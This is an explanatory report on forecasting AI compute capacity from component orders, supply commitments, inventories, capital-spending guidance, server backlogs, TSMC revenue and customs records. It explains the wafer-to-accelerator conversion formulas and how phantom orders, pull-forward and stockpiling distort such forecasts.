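# Forecasting AI compute capacity from component orders and procurement data, and how stockpiling distorts the forecast

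## How does an order for components become working AI compute?

AI compute capacity is the computing power available for training and running AI models. Nearly all of it comes from accelerators, chips built for AI calculation, such as the graphics processors (GPUs) that Nvidia sells or the Tensor Processing Units (TPUs) that Google designs for its own data centres. There is no public count of these chips, but every accelerator needs parts that only a few companies make, and buyers order those parts months or years before the finished machine runs. Analysts therefore use these orders to estimate how much compute there will be and who will own it, drawing on company filings, customs records, suppliers' sales figures and press reports of who has booked which factory's output.

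Investors and governments both use the results. For example, US policy on exporting Nvidia's H200 chip to China requires a showing that the exports will not reduce the semiconductor capacity available to American customers. Epoch AI, a research institute that publishes data on the inputs to AI, produces much of the public calculations in this field, and its *AI chip components documentation* lists that test among the uses for its estimates. How much an order reveals about future compute depends on how long it takes to turn the components into running machines, and on how firmly anyone has committed to doing so.

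### From wafer to data centre

One example is Nvidia's B300, the accelerator that came to make up most of the computing power the company sells, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Nvidia designs the chip but owns no chip factory. The design work alone takes a year or longer for a leading AI chip, according to Grunewald and Phenicie's *How AI Chips Are Made*. Nvidia then sends the design files to TSMC, the Taiwanese contract manufacturer that runs about 90% of the world's most advanced chip production. TSMC builds up the circuits layer by layer, in hundreds of steps, on a wafer, which is a silicon disc 30 centimetres across. Machines cut the wafer into rectangular dies and test them. The dies that pass are the logic dies, the part of the accelerator that calculates.

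A logic die needs fast memory beside it. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in parallel with the logic dies. SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall* describes HBM as eight or twelve layers of DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, stacked on a base die. A B300 carries 288 gigabytes of it. Advanced packaging then joins the logic and memory. In TSMC's process, CoWoS (chip-on-wafer-on-substrate), the dies and HBM stacks sit side by side on a thin silicon layer with very dense wiring, because conventional packaging cannot fit enough connections between them. When this step fails, the logic and memory already attached are scrapped too.

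Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its components data assumes that packaging starts, and the HBM is committed, about eight weeks before the finished accelerator goes on sale. It assumes that the logic wafer is finished about ten weeks before the sale date, with a range of eight to fourteen. Epoch AI gives longer times for logic elsewhere, twelve weeks in its *FAQ* and sixteen in a separate analysis. The ten weeks start when TSMC ships the completed wafer, so they exclude its time in the factory, which as a rule of thumb is another three months or so for chips this advanced. The total is about five to six months from blank wafer to saleable accelerator.

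The lead time, which is how long a buyer waits, includes the queue as well as the time the factories need. In November 2026, new orders for B300s faced a wait of 26 to 40 weeks, according to eTeknix's *New NVIDIA B300 Chip Orders Face Up to 40-Week Delays*, which relays supply-chain sources in the Taiwanese press. Orders already under way were still arriving on schedule. So a longer lead time is mostly evidence of a longer queue, and doesn't necessarily mean that any factory has slowed down.

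Suppliers cannot shorten the queue quickly. In *The Great AI Silicon Shortage*, Chiam, Xie and Wang (2026) attribute the shortage of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers to a lack of cleanroom space, which must be built before equipment can be installed. They expect TSMC to fall short of demand for two years. They estimate that moving 5% of the 3-nanometre wafers planned for smartphones in 2026 to AI chips would yield logic for roughly 100,000 more of Nvidia's Rubin GPUs, the successors to the B300's generation, but only if enough memory and packaging were also available. The scarcest component limits output, and which component is scarcest changes over time. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026), it was packaging in late 2024 and early 2025, then HBM later in 2025. Chiam, Xie and Wang, writing in March 2026, identify it as logic wafers. A large order for memory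 alone is therefore weak evidence that more accelerators will be built.

Before a finished accelerator can be used, Nvidia or a server maker such as Dell must mount it on a circuit board with central processors, power chips and networking. Most often, 72 of these GPUs share one rack. Shortages of the other parts can delay the whole server. Evertiq's *Extended lead times for key components weigh on server growth* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the research firm TrendForce put lead times for circuit boards and central processors at nearly a year, and expected those for power-management chips to grow from 21–26 weeks to 35–40. Because of these delays, TrendForce cut its forecast of growth in 2026 server shipments from close to 20% to about 13%, although demand had not fallen. By November one supplier cited waits of up to 30 months for circuit-board orders, according to TechRadar's *First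 RAM, now circuit boards*, though that looks like an extreme case.

Finally, the racks need a site with a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity. On Nvidia's *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026), its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that land, power and the building shell are often two or three years out. (The call took place in August 2026, as Nvidia's fiscal year runs almost a year ahead of the calendar.) If the site is ready, bringing the racks into production can be quick. Nvidia's largest cloud customers, the hyperscalers, did this with the new Vera Rubin systems in about a month, according to the company in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*.

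Many of these waits overlap, so their sum overstates the total. A buyer with a powered building and a server maker that already holds the other parts could expect a B300 ordered in November 2026 to be working after 30 to 44 weeks, which is the quoted delivery time plus a month. If the server maker still has to order boards and processors, the wait is closer to a year. A buyer who starts from bare land needs two to three years and can wait until well into that period to order chips. Projects may need another 60, 90 or 120 days when customers bring Dell in late, according to a Dell executive quoted in EconoTimes' *Dell Urges Earlier AI Planning as Component Shortages Strain Timelines* (2026).

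### How firm is an order?

News reports use "order", "deal" and "commitment" loosely, for agreements with very different legal obligations. The stages below run from the weakest evidence of future compute to the strongest. The duties listed for each stage are typical, but terms vary by contract.

| Stage | What it obliges the parties to do |
|---|---|
| Announcement | Nothing. |
| Letter of intent | Normally nothing about buying or supplying; sometimes to keep terms confidential or to negotiate in good faith. |
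| Purchase order, once the supplier accepts it | The supplier must deliver a stated quantity at a stated price, and the buyer must pay. Many orders let the buyer cancel or reschedule up to some date. |
| Take-or-pay contract | The buyer must pay for a minimum quantity whether or not it takes the goods. The supplier must keep that quantity available. |
| Prepayment | The buyer has already paid some of the price. The supplier owes goods, or a refund if the contract provides for one. |
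| Delivery | The buyer owes whatever remains of the price. The supplier owes little beyond warranty and support. |
| Installation | No new duty between buyer and chip supplier. A landlord, if there is one, must provide space, power and cooling. |
| Operation | The owner must provide computing time to any customers who have rented it. |

Companies often combine different stages in one figure. Nvidia (2025) listed among the highlights of its autumn 2025 results an announced partnership with OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to deploy at least 10 gigawatts of Nvidia systems. (Data-centre projects usually state their size as electrical power.) By August 2026 Nvidia put OpenAI's "existing and planned commitments" at about 12 gigawatts. That total combines what OpenAI has signed for with what it plans to sign for, and outsiders cannot separate the two from the number alone.

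Orders that a supplier expects are less reliable than orders it has received. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, told investors in November 2025 that "sizable purchase orders never materialized" in China that quarter, which she blamed on geopolitics and growing Chinese competition (call transcript reproduced in Climateer Investing, 2025). In late 2026, by contrast, Nvidia was absorbing higher component costs to honour customers' existing orders at the agreed prices, and it expected its gross margin to drop from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% in a single quarter as a result. This suggests that Nvidia treats the orders it has received as commitments.

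Nvidia is also a buyer. In October 2026 it had $390 billion in supply commitments, which are components and factory capacity it has agreed to buy. Such commitments can lead to losses. When the US government began to require licences for Nvidia's H20 chip in spring 2025, the company took a $4.5 billion charge for stock and purchase obligations it could no longer use. Nvidia also offers take-or-pay terms as a seller. It now guarantees some smaller cloud companies a minimum revenue on part of a data centre's capacity, which makes lenders more willing to finance construction.

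A prepayment is stronger evidence of demand than a signed commitment, though it may pay for capacity that does not exist yet. Kress has indicated that Nvidia could prepay suppliers to speed up their expansion, and Epoch AI notes reports that large customers offered SK Hynix money for whole new production lines, including the lithography machines. Such an offer is good evidence that the buyer wants the memory, but much weaker evidence of when it will arrive.

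The period an agreement covers matters as much as how firm it is. In August 2026, Nvidia announced that Amazon's cloud division would deploy another 2 million Nvidia GPUs from that quarter until the middle of 2028. Spread evenly over eight quarters, that is 250,000 GPUs a quarter.

### Counting compute

Accelerators differ so much in power that a count of chips means little. Analysts therefore convert them into H100-equivalents, after the Nvidia H100, the leading AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI does this by each chip's peak speed in 8-bit operations per second, 8-bit numbers being a coarse format that AI models tolerate well. If there are *n*ᵢ chips of type *i*, each with peak speed *p*ᵢ, then

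H100-equivalents = Σ *n*ᵢ × *p*ᵢ / *p*(H100).

A thousand accelerators with 2.5 times the H100's peak speed count as 2,500 H100-equivalents. The unit is approximate because real workloads seldom reach peak speed, and two chips with the same peak can perform quite differently if one has more memory. By this measure, the chips sold or delivered worldwide had passed 15 million H100-equivalents when Epoch AI launched its explorer. Running all at once, they would draw more than 10 gigawatts, about twice New York City's average consumption, excluding the servers and buildings around them.

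Compute capacity can refer to several quantities. Quarterly sales measure how fast new chips reach buyers. The total stock is everything sold so far minus what owners have retired. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its chip sales data puts a chip's life at three to six years, and because sales have grown so fast, most chips ever sold are still young, so few have been retired. Running capacity is smaller than the stock, since some sold chips sit in warehouses or in halls that have no power yet. Nvidia expected the smaller cloud companies to finish 2026 with 8 gigawatts installed, up from about 3 at the end of 2025. Installed figures like these are closer to working compute than any sales figure.

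Factories also make chips that go unsold. Reuters reported that Nvidia held around 700,000 H200s at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI thinks were probably meant for China. Those chips had used up wafers, memory and packaging, so an analyst counting components would have included them even though they were missing from sales figures.

### Why an order can overstate future compute

An order may be larger than the buyer needs. A buyer that expects a supplier to fill only half of each request has a reason to ask for double, or to place the same request with several suppliers and cancel the surplus when supply eases. These inflated or duplicate requests are called phantom orders. An order may also come early because the buyer fears a price rise or an export ban and buys now what it would have bought next year, which is called pull-forward. Some orders were never firm, such as those based on an announcement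 or a letter of intent. Buyers may also stockpile. In denial stockpiling, a buyer wants the goods chiefly so that rivals cannot have them. Precautionary stockpiling is more common, and means holding more than the buyer currently needs as insurance against shortage, higher prices or a ban.

These cases affect a forecast differently. Suppose a company needs 100,000 accelerators a year. If it buys 150,000 this year and 50,000 next year, its two-year total is still 200,000, but an analyst who extends the first year's figure will expect 300,000. If it orders 200,000 and cancels half, the surplus never exists. If it puts 30,000 in a warehouse as insurance, they raise the count of sold compute but not of running compute. If it buys HBM that it will not build into anything, its own compute does not grow, and other companies make fewer accelerators than they otherwise could have.

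## Which records show what companies plan to build?

No company publishes a timetable of the accelerators it will install over the next three years, so analysts piece one together from records kept for other reasons, mostly accounting and tax. The earliest records tend to be the vaguest. A supply contract may become public three years before the chips that depend on it, but without a quantity or a price, whereas a customs entry describes goods that have already arrived.

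### What Nvidia has agreed to buy

Nvidia's supply commitments extend furthest into the future. They stood at $50.3 billion in October 2025, when Nvidia said it was ordering early "to secure long lead-time components", meet demand for its current chips and prepare for later ones. Fortune (2026) reports $95.2 billion for January 2026. According to Tom's Hardware, the next three quarterly figures were $119 billion, $279 billion and $390 billion, the last for 25 October 2026. The total rose almost eightfold in a year, while Nvidia's reported quarterly revenue only doubled.

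Nvidia also reports when it expects to take the goods and capacity: $69 billion by late January 2027, when its fiscal year ends, $203 billion in the following fiscal year, $92 billion in the one after that and $26 billion later. About 70% of the total therefore falls due by January 2028. At Nvidia's usual margins, components on this scale would support sales several times as large.

Nvidia attributes the latest increase mainly to memory contracts that run for several years, which makes the total harder to interpret. For example, a company that buys $10 billion of memory a year on one-year contracts has $10 billion in commitments. If it moves to three-year contracts and the price doubles, its commitments rise to $60 billion, but it still receives the same number of gigabytes a year. Something similar happened in 2026. Contract prices for DRAM rose 93–98% in the first quarter and 58–63% in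 the second, roughly tripling in six months, according to *AI infrastructure supply and demand* (2026), a survey of disclosures by 42 companies. Nvidia's HBM contracts may follow a different price path, and some of the increase in its commitments is surely extra volume, but Nvidia does not publish how much.

Other chip designers' commitments have grown even more abruptly. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, had $128.1 billion in commitments in June 2026, up from $132 million at the end of its previous fiscal year. Growth in output could not explain an increase that large, so Broadcom has presumably signed long-term contracts for supplies it used to buy order by order. AMD's commitments rose from $9.4 billion to $30.3 billion.

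Nvidia publishes the figure about three weeks after the quarter ends, but doesn't name the suppliers or say how much of the money is for wafers, memory or packaging. Its press releases give some of this detail. Nvidia (2026) announced in November that Kinsus, a Taiwanese maker of substrates (the small boards on which packaged chips sit), would expand the capacity it dedicates to Nvidia by more than 3.5 times. Production should start in the second half of 2027, and Kinsus is aiming for the full addition in the third quarter of 2028. An agreement like that, however large, can add little output before 2028. Letters of intent, such as those OpenAI signed for memory in 2025, would normally not appear among a company's commitments.

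Totals reported in the press often include items that are not purchases. The headline figure in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia amassed $530 billion in financial guarantees to corner the AI market* includes the $279 billion of supply commitments from July and up to $108.5 billion that Nvidia would owe only if its partners failed to pay their own bills.

### Inventories and prepayments

Inventories give less warning than commitments because they are goods a company already holds, and they can rise for more than one reason. Nvidia's inventory grew from $15.0 billion to $19.8 billion in one quarter in autumn 2025. Parts waiting for a new product would raise inventory, and so would finished chips that nobody is allowed to buy, like the H200s Nvidia probably meant for China.

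The inventory that customers report is nearly useless for forecasting. Accounting rules put servers that a company will use itself under property and equipment, whether they are running or still in their boxes, so a hyperscaler could stockpile GPUs without its inventory changing. Microsoft (2026) reported only $1.4 billion of inventory in June 2026, after spending $115.9 billion on property and equipment over the year.

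Prepayments are firmer evidence, because the company has already paid. The chip designer Marvell has paid $870 million in deposits to reserve wafers and substrates, plus $1 billion in other prepayments. Suppliers' accounts can confirm such payments, but some combine them with money not yet received, as Micron does in its $22 billion of "customer deposits and commitments". A less obvious example is in Microsoft's cash-flow statement, where the "other investing" line went from an inflow of $2.3 billion in fiscal 2025 to an outflow of $19.9 billion in fiscal 2026. Microsoft says the change was mainly "to facilitate the purchase of components". Neither its capital spending nor its table of purchase commitments includes this money, so an analyst who reads only those two would miss it.

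### The hyperscalers' two trillion dollars

*Hyperscalers commit nearly $2 trillion to secure AI hardware and memory* (Shilov, August 2026) adds up the equivalent obligations of four hyperscalers: $811 billion for Alphabet (Google's parent), $678 billion for Microsoft, $349.3 billion for Meta and about $130 billion for Amazon.

The Microsoft figure looks like a mistake. The survey of 42 companies lists the same $678 billion as Microsoft's contracted future revenue, which is money customers have agreed to pay Microsoft. Microsoft's annual report lists $194.1 billion in its own purchase commitments and $34.6 billion in construction commitments. With those numbers, the total is about $1.5 trillion.

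Shilov's figures also seem to leave out leases that the companies have signed but that have not yet begun. Reuters counted $1.09 trillion of these at five companies, mostly for data centres (*AI data-center race builds $1 trillion lease burden for Big Tech*, The Spokesman-Review, 2026). Such a lease appears only in the notes to the accounts until the building is ready for use, when the company must record it as a liability. The table shows both kinds of obligation in billions of dollars and uses Microsoft's own figures.

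| Company | Purchases and construction | Leases not yet begun | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | 811 | 85 | 896 |
| Microsoft | 229 | 329 | 558 |
| Meta | 349 | 347 | 696 |
| Amazon | about 130 | 137 | about 267 |
| All four | about 1,519 | 898 | about 2,417 |

The result agrees with a separate count by Bloomberg in July 2026. 华尔街见闻's *美国四大科技巨头竞逐AI，支出承诺总计超2万亿美元* reports that Bloomberg counted nearly $2.4 trillion in commitments for the same four companies, including $902 billion for Alphabet and close to $700 billion for Meta. The total would have been almost $2.9 trillion if Bloomberg had used $678 billion for Microsoft's purchases. By the end of October, Bloomberg's count had passed $3 trillion, but it now included the cloud company Oracle. Capital's *Giganții tehnologici au angajat peste 3.000 de miliarde de dolari* attributes about $1.3 trillion of that to leases and $1.9 trillion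 to other purchases.

These totals cover energy contracts and buildings as well as equipment, so none of them represents accelerator orders alone. Alphabet's and Amazon's totals include content licences, and part of Meta's is for consumer devices such as headsets. Amazon's leases also cover warehouses and aircraft.

The bigger difficulty is that the commitments cover different periods. A 15-year lease costing $2 billion a year adds $30 billion to the total on the day a company signs it, and some of Meta's leases run for 30 years. Oracle's $260 billion is for leases that mostly last 15 to 19 years and begin between its fiscal years 2027 and 2029. Microsoft has $194.1 billion in purchase commitments, which it says relate mainly to data centres, and $169.0 billion of that falls due within twelve months. For a forecast of compute in 2027, that $169 billion is more useful than Oracle's entire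 $260 billion. Microsoft publishes its purchase commitments only once a year, so Bloomberg's October count had to use the June figure.

Leases are more useful for estimating when buildings will be ready. The start dates of Oracle's leases show roughly when it expects to have new halls, in some cases before anyone has ordered chips to fill them. But some leases let the tenant avoid future payments under certain conditions, according to Investor.bg's *Oracle оглавява вълната от наеми на центрове за данни*.

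### Capital-spending guidance

Companies also tell investors each quarter how much they expect to spend on long-lived assets such as servers and buildings. This guidance usually covers the current year, with hints about the next, and is the figure news reports quote most. Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend $725 billion in 2026, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Skyrocketing component prices push Big Tech capex to record $725 billion* (2026). In August Nvidia cited expectations that the five largest hyperscalers would spend nearly $800 billion in 2026 and $1.3 trillion in 2027, though Nvidia has an interest in high expectations.

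Spending guidance is given in dollars, so it rises when prices rise. Microsoft attributed $25 billion of a $190 billion budget to higher prices for memory chips and other components, so about 13% of the budget bought no additional equipment. When Amazon raised its 2026 forecast from about $200 billion to about $220 billion, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, attributed the increase to the cost of memory. Most of that 10% increase probably did not represent additional compute.

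Even with prices held constant, only part of capital spending goes on chips. Deloitte (2026) estimates that a typical one-gigawatt data centre costs $38 billion, of which servers make up about 60%. The rest goes on the building, its power and cooling, and other equipment. Capital spending also covers items like staff laptops and usually leaves out rented data centres.

Definitions of capital spending also vary. Microsoft's total for the year to June 2026 was $140.6 billion including one type of lease, and $115.9 billion counting only cash paid for property and equipment. Microsoft has since decided to assume a longer life for its buildings, an accounting change that takes $15 billion off the figure it reports without reducing the number of servers.

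### Server makers' backlogs

A backlog is the value of orders that a company has accepted but not yet delivered. A server maker's backlog is closer to installed compute than most of the records above, because the goods are complete machines. Dell finished the quarter to 1 May 2026 with an AI server backlog of $51.3 billion, a little over three times its AI server sales of $16.1 billion that quarter. It published the backlog figure four weeks later.

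Deloitte counts more than $122 billion of orders across five server and networking firms. The total combines Dell's backlog, $39 billion of new orders at Supermicro, a $21 billion "pipeline" at Lenovo, $5.9 billion of backlog at HPE and $5.3 billion of orders that Cisco had taken since its fiscal year began. A pipeline usually means deals the company hopes to win, and Cisco may already have shipped some of its orders. Deloitte warns that the firms' measures are not standardised and describes the backlogs as "vulnerable to cancellation".

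Backlog figures seldom show who the customers are or whether they have placed the same order with another supplier. They also leave out the machines that hyperscalers order directly from contract manufacturers such as Foxconn. A long backlog may also mean that customers are not ready for delivery. Supermicro's chief executive, Charles Liang, attributed a weak quarter partly to customers who were short of power, cooling and networking. Companies can also stop publishing their backlogs. Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centres, reported a backlog of $15.0 billion for the end of 2025 and a 252% rise in orders, and has disclosed neither figure since.

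### TSMC's monthly revenue

Taiwan requires listed companies to publish each month's revenue by the tenth of the following month. TSMC makes nearly every leading AI chip, and its revenue figure comes out sooner than any of the other records in this section. If Epoch AI is right that a finished logic wafer takes about ten weeks to become an accelerator on sale, TSMC's revenue should lead accelerator sales by roughly two months.

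TSMC's monthly revenue figure combines sales to all its customers, including the makers of phones and laptops. In July 2026 it was up 44.7% from a year earlier. If AI chips had made up a third of revenue a year earlier, the same total could result from AI revenue doubling while everything else grew by 17%, or from AI revenue growing by 60% while everything else grew by 37%. TSMC's quarterly reports divide revenue among broad markets and generations of technology, but they arrive later and don't list revenue for each customer.

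Revenue also doesn't measure demand when the factories are full. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in July that tight packaging capacity was limiting customers' growth. Revenue then rises when TSMC adds capacity or raises prices, and orders could double without changing it.

Revenue is also a poor guide to how powerful the chips are. Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, but Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that their combined computing power doubled, because newer, faster chips made up more of the total.

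### Customs records

When an accelerator or a server crosses a border, the importer declares what it is, what it is worth and where it came from. Governments publish monthly totals from these declarations, usually a month or two later. The totals cover only goods that have been delivered, so they contain no phantom orders. However, forecasters can use them to predict new compute only as far ahead as the time it takes to install a server.

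In October 2026 Epoch AI launched its AI Chip Imports explorer, which combines customs records from around the world with data on domestic production. Customs records alone would miss chips made and installed in the same country. Epoch estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

One customs code can cover both AI servers and ordinary ones, so the analyst has to infer which is which, for example from the average value per unit. The public totals also rarely name the buyer, so they can show that compute reached Texas but not who bought it. Goods often cross more than one border, which can lead to double counting. An accelerator made in Taiwan, built into a server in Mexico and installed in Texas appears in both Mexican and American imports, so adding the two totals counts it twice unless the analyst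 subtracts the duplicate. Smuggled chips appear under a false description or not at all.

### Interviews with suppliers

Research firms such as SemiAnalysis and TrendForce fill some of these gaps by talking to people at component makers, assemblers and customers, who can tell them what filings omit, such as how much each buyer has booked and at what price. SemiAnalysis estimates that SK Hynix could charge Nvidia $3.00–3.30 per gigabit in 2027 for HBM4, the newest generation of HBM, and other leading buyers such as AMD and Google $3.70–4.10. At those prices, the memory for an accelerator with 288 gigabytes would cost Nvidia about $6,900–7,600 and the others $8,500–9,400. An analyst who used AMD's price to convert Nvidia's memory spending into gigabytes would underestimate the gigabytes bought by about a fifth.

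Interviews can also reveal doubts that companies leave out of their accounts. The Wall Street Journal reported that in August 2026 Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, told senior colleagues he was worried about the volume of wafers and memory the company had agreed to buy, as its largest customers turned to other chips. If the report is accurate, it is a reason not to treat the commitments as a direct measure of the demand Nvidia expected.

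Outsiders can't check most claims made in interviews. Suppliers have reasons to exaggerate shortages, since buyers who fear one accept higher prices. The same rumour can also reach several research firms and look like independent confirmation. Interviews seem most trustworthy where a later filing can confirm them, as with the broad shift to long-term contracts for memory, and least trustworthy on exact volumes for a single customer.

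### How adding records counts the same chips twice

These records describe different points in one supply chain, so their totals overlap. If a cloud company orders 1,000 accelerators from Nvidia at an assumed price of $40,000 each, the order totals $40 million, and Nvidia buys about $7 million of HBM from a memory maker to fill it. Adding the two orders gives $47 million, which would suggest 1,175 accelerators. But the cloud company's $40 million already pays for the memory, and only 1,000 accelerators will be built. Counting units makes the error larger, because 1,000 accelerators in one record and memory for 1,000 in the other can be mistaken for 2,000 accelerators.

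In real supply chains, one company's plan can appear in the records of several others. Amazon's plan to deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs will show up in Amazon's spending, in Nvidia's supply commitments for parts, and in the order books of memory makers such as Micron. By September 2026, Micron had contracts for more than 75% of the next year's output, according to finanzen.at's *Nvidia Is Reserving Memory Years Ahead. Here's What That Means for Micron* (2026).

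When one company rents computing capacity from another, the same chips may be behind obligations at both. Microsoft, for example, has a $9.7 billion contract for computing capacity with IREN, a smaller cloud company that has about 150,000 GPUs installed or on order. Nvidia also rents computing capacity for its own research. Its agreements for cloud services and data-centre leases rose from $74 billion to $102 billion in the quarter to October, according to ABC Color's *Nvidia no ha efectuado pagos por sus garantías* (2026). If the cloud companies fill that capacity with Nvidia hardware, Nvidia is renting chips it sold.

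Adding Nvidia's $390 billion to the hyperscalers' trillions would count some of the same hardware twice. It is safer to count at one stage, usually the finished accelerator, and use the other records as checks. For example, if customers have ordered 100,000 accelerators and Nvidia has bought parts for 120,000, the total is at most 120,000, not 220,000. The parts for the extra 20,000 are either a bet on future orders or a stockpile.

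### What acquisitions reveal

A company's orders show what it wants from its suppliers. Buying a supplier, landlord or power developer also shows what the company thinks it can't reliably get by ordering.

In December 2025, for example, Alphabet agreed to pay $4.75 billion in cash, and to take on debt, for Intersect, which develops power plants and data-centre sites. The deal included a team and several gigawatts of projects in development or under construction. According to the survey of 42 companies, a new site takes a median of 61 months to go from requesting a grid connection to operating, so Alphabet gained time as well as land and equipment. The deal suggests that Alphabet expected electricity to limit its expansion after it had secured its chips, which orders for TPUs would not have shown. But many of the projects were already intended for Google, so an analyst who had already counted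 them should not count them again because the owner changed.

In March 2025, AMD completed its purchase of ZT Systems, which designs and builds servers for hyperscalers, for about $4.9 billion. AMD kept the design engineers and within two months had agreed to sell the factories to the manufacturer Sanmina. The purchase was evidence that AMD meant to sell complete racks in competition with Nvidia, though it was easy to mistake for a move into server production. It gave little indication of how many racks AMD planned to sell.

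An announced acquisition may also fall through. In July 2025 CoreWeave, a cloud company that rents out Nvidia GPUs, agreed to buy its landlord Core Scientific for about $9 billion in shares, partly to eliminate more than $10 billion in future rent. Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the offer that October. If they had accepted, CoreWeave's lease obligations would have fallen by billions of dollars even though no machines had been switched off.

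Many purchases by AI companies are unrelated to capacity. In September 2026, Nvidia announced that it would buy Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, for $12.9 billion (Kyal, 2026, *Nvidia postQ*). The acquisition adds users and software but no chips or power.

Guarantees can also show where a company has secured a site without an acquisition. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed to back about 4.25 gigawatts of data centres that SB Energy is building in Ohio. OpenAI will lease the nine buildings for 20 years and, with some exceptions, fill them only with Nvidia hardware. The guarantees take effect one building at a time, as each is ready for service, and Nvidia expects the first in its fiscal year 2029, which begins in early 2028. An analyst therefore knows the site's location, tenant, size and approximate opening date, probably well before OpenAI has to order most of the chips.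 Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said the site could support multiple upgrade cycles, according to SiliconANGLE, so its 4.25 gigawatts could account for several rounds of GPU orders.

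## How are component quantities turned into an estimate of compute?

Most of these records are in wafers, gigabytes or dollars, but a forecast of compute requires a number of accelerators. To convert them, an analyst has to know what each accelerator contains and how much material factories waste in making it. Epoch AI publishes a detailed version of this conversion, which starts from chip designers' revenue, estimates how many chips they sold, and then calculates the wafers, packaging and HBM those chips used. A forecaster can use the same formulas in the opposite direction, to estimate future accelerator production from the components suppliers expect to make.

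### From revenue to chips sold

Nvidia reports its data-centre "compute" revenue every quarter, separately from networking. Epoch AI assumes that 95–99% of this money pays for hardware and the rest for software and cloud services. It then divides the hardware revenue among chip models, mostly using remarks from Nvidia's earnings calls, and divides each model's share by an estimated average price:

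chips sold of one model = compute revenue × hardware share × model's share of revenue ÷ average price

Suppose Nvidia's compute revenue is $40 billion in a quarter, 97% of it is hardware, and the B300 accounts for half of the hardware revenue. If each B300 sells for $43,000, Nvidia would have sold about 450,000 of them. Epoch AI puts the price between $38,000 and $49,000, which gives a range of about 400,000 to 510,000.

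Nvidia does not publish its prices, and most reported prices are for whole racks. Analysts' figures for a rack of 72 B200s, the B300's predecessor, range from $2.6 million to $3.5 million, or $36,000 to $49,000 per GPU. These figures include networking, which Nvidia records separately, and some parts sold by server makers. Epoch AI estimates $33,000 to $42,000 for a B200 in such a rack, and describes its choice of range as "somewhat unprincipled".

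Jensen Huang provided one direct check when he disclosed that, by October 2025, Nvidia had shipped 4 million Hopper GPUs (the H100 and H200) and 3 million Blackwell GPUs (mainly the B200 and B300) outside China. Epoch AI's model gave 4.3 million and 2.54 million. The combined count is only 2% too low because the two errors partly cancel. But the estimate is about 7% too low in H100-equivalents, because a Blackwell GPU has about 2.5 times the H100's peak speed in the racks most buyers choose.

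The Hopper figure is also a weaker test than it looks, because its agreement with Nvidia's disclosure comes partly from fitting the model to that disclosure. When Epoch AI fixed a bug in its Nvidia code in January 2026, the corrected model gave more Hopper GPUs than Nvidia had disclosed, so Epoch AI raised its price assumptions until the total was close to its earlier value.

Google does not publish how many TPUs it buys from Broadcom, so the calculation needs more steps. You, Somala and Edelman (2025), in *AI Chip Sales Documentation*, take Broadcom's AI chip revenue of about $20 billion in 2025, attribute 65% of it to custom accelerators, and estimate that roughly $12 billion of that came from Google. They then work out a price from what the chip costs to make:

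price = manufacturing cost ÷ (1 − Broadcom's gross margin)

The seventh-generation TPU costs an estimated $4,600 to $5,500 to make, and Broadcom's margin is probably 50–65%, which implies a price between $9,800 and $14,700, with a median of $12,000. If Google had spent the whole $12 billion on this chip at the median price, it would have received a million. But it also bought older TPUs at about $4,000 to $6,000 each, so the number of chips depends heavily on which generations Broadcom was making in each quarter.

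### From chips sold to components used

Once the number of chips is known, three formulas give the components they used. Yield is the fraction of items that pass testing.

- Logic wafers = accelerators ÷ (accelerators' worth of dies per wafer × die yield × packaging yield)
- Packaging wafers = accelerators ÷ (packages per wafer × packaging yield)
- HBM spending = accelerators × gigabytes per accelerator × price per gigabyte ÷ packaging yield

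Packaging yield appears in all three because a failed package also wastes its logic and memory.

The B200 has two logic dies of about 800 square millimetres each. Around 62 dies of that size fit on a wafer, enough for 31 accelerators before yield losses. Epoch AI's central estimate of die yield is 60%, with a range of 40–70%, and its range for packaging yield is 65–95%. It assumes each B200 has 192 gigabytes of HBM at about $15 per gigabyte. At 60% die yield and 80% packaging yield, making 100,000 working B200s takes about 6,700 logic wafers and $360 million of HBM.

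To find the number of packages per wafer, Epoch AI adds up the area of the dies and memory stacks, estimates the size of the interposer (the thin silicon layer they sit on), and counts how many interposers fit on a 300-millimetre wafer. In a B200, the two dies and eight 11-by-11-millimetre memory stacks cover about 2,570 square millimetres. With the gaps between them, the interposer measures roughly 54 by 55 millimetres, and 16 of those fit on a wafer. The 100,000 B200s therefore need about 7,800 packaging wafers.

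#### Putting components in the right quarter

Epoch AI uses the lags described earlier to assign some of the components in each quarter's sales to the previous quarter. The logic lag is ten weeks of a thirteen-week quarter, so the model assigns 10/13 of the logic wafers (77%) to the previous quarter and the rest to the quarter of sale. The lag for packaging and HBM is eight weeks, and the model rounds the split to two-thirds in the previous quarter and one-third in the quarter of sale. If Nvidia sells 300,000 GPUs in the first quarter of a year, the model places the packaging for 200,000 of them in the previous quarter and the packaging for the other 100,000 in the first quarter.

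The logic lag starts when the wafer is completed because TSMC records revenue when it ships wafers. The packaging lag starts when packaging begins because packaging supply figures measure production line capacity, and a chip takes up capacity as soon as it enters the line.

#### Counting chips that nobody has bought yet

Some components are in products that Nvidia has not yet sold. To include them, Epoch AI uses the inventory on Nvidia's balance sheet, which was $21.4 billion in late January 2026.

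| Stage | Value | Assumed use of components |
|---|---|---|
| Raw materials | $3.8 billion | About half of the GPU-related part is HBM (range 30–70%) |
| Work in process | $8.8 billion | About 70% has reached packaging and has used logic, packaging and HBM (range 55–82%); the rest has used only logic |
| Finished goods | $8.8 billion | Complete accelerators, which have used all three |

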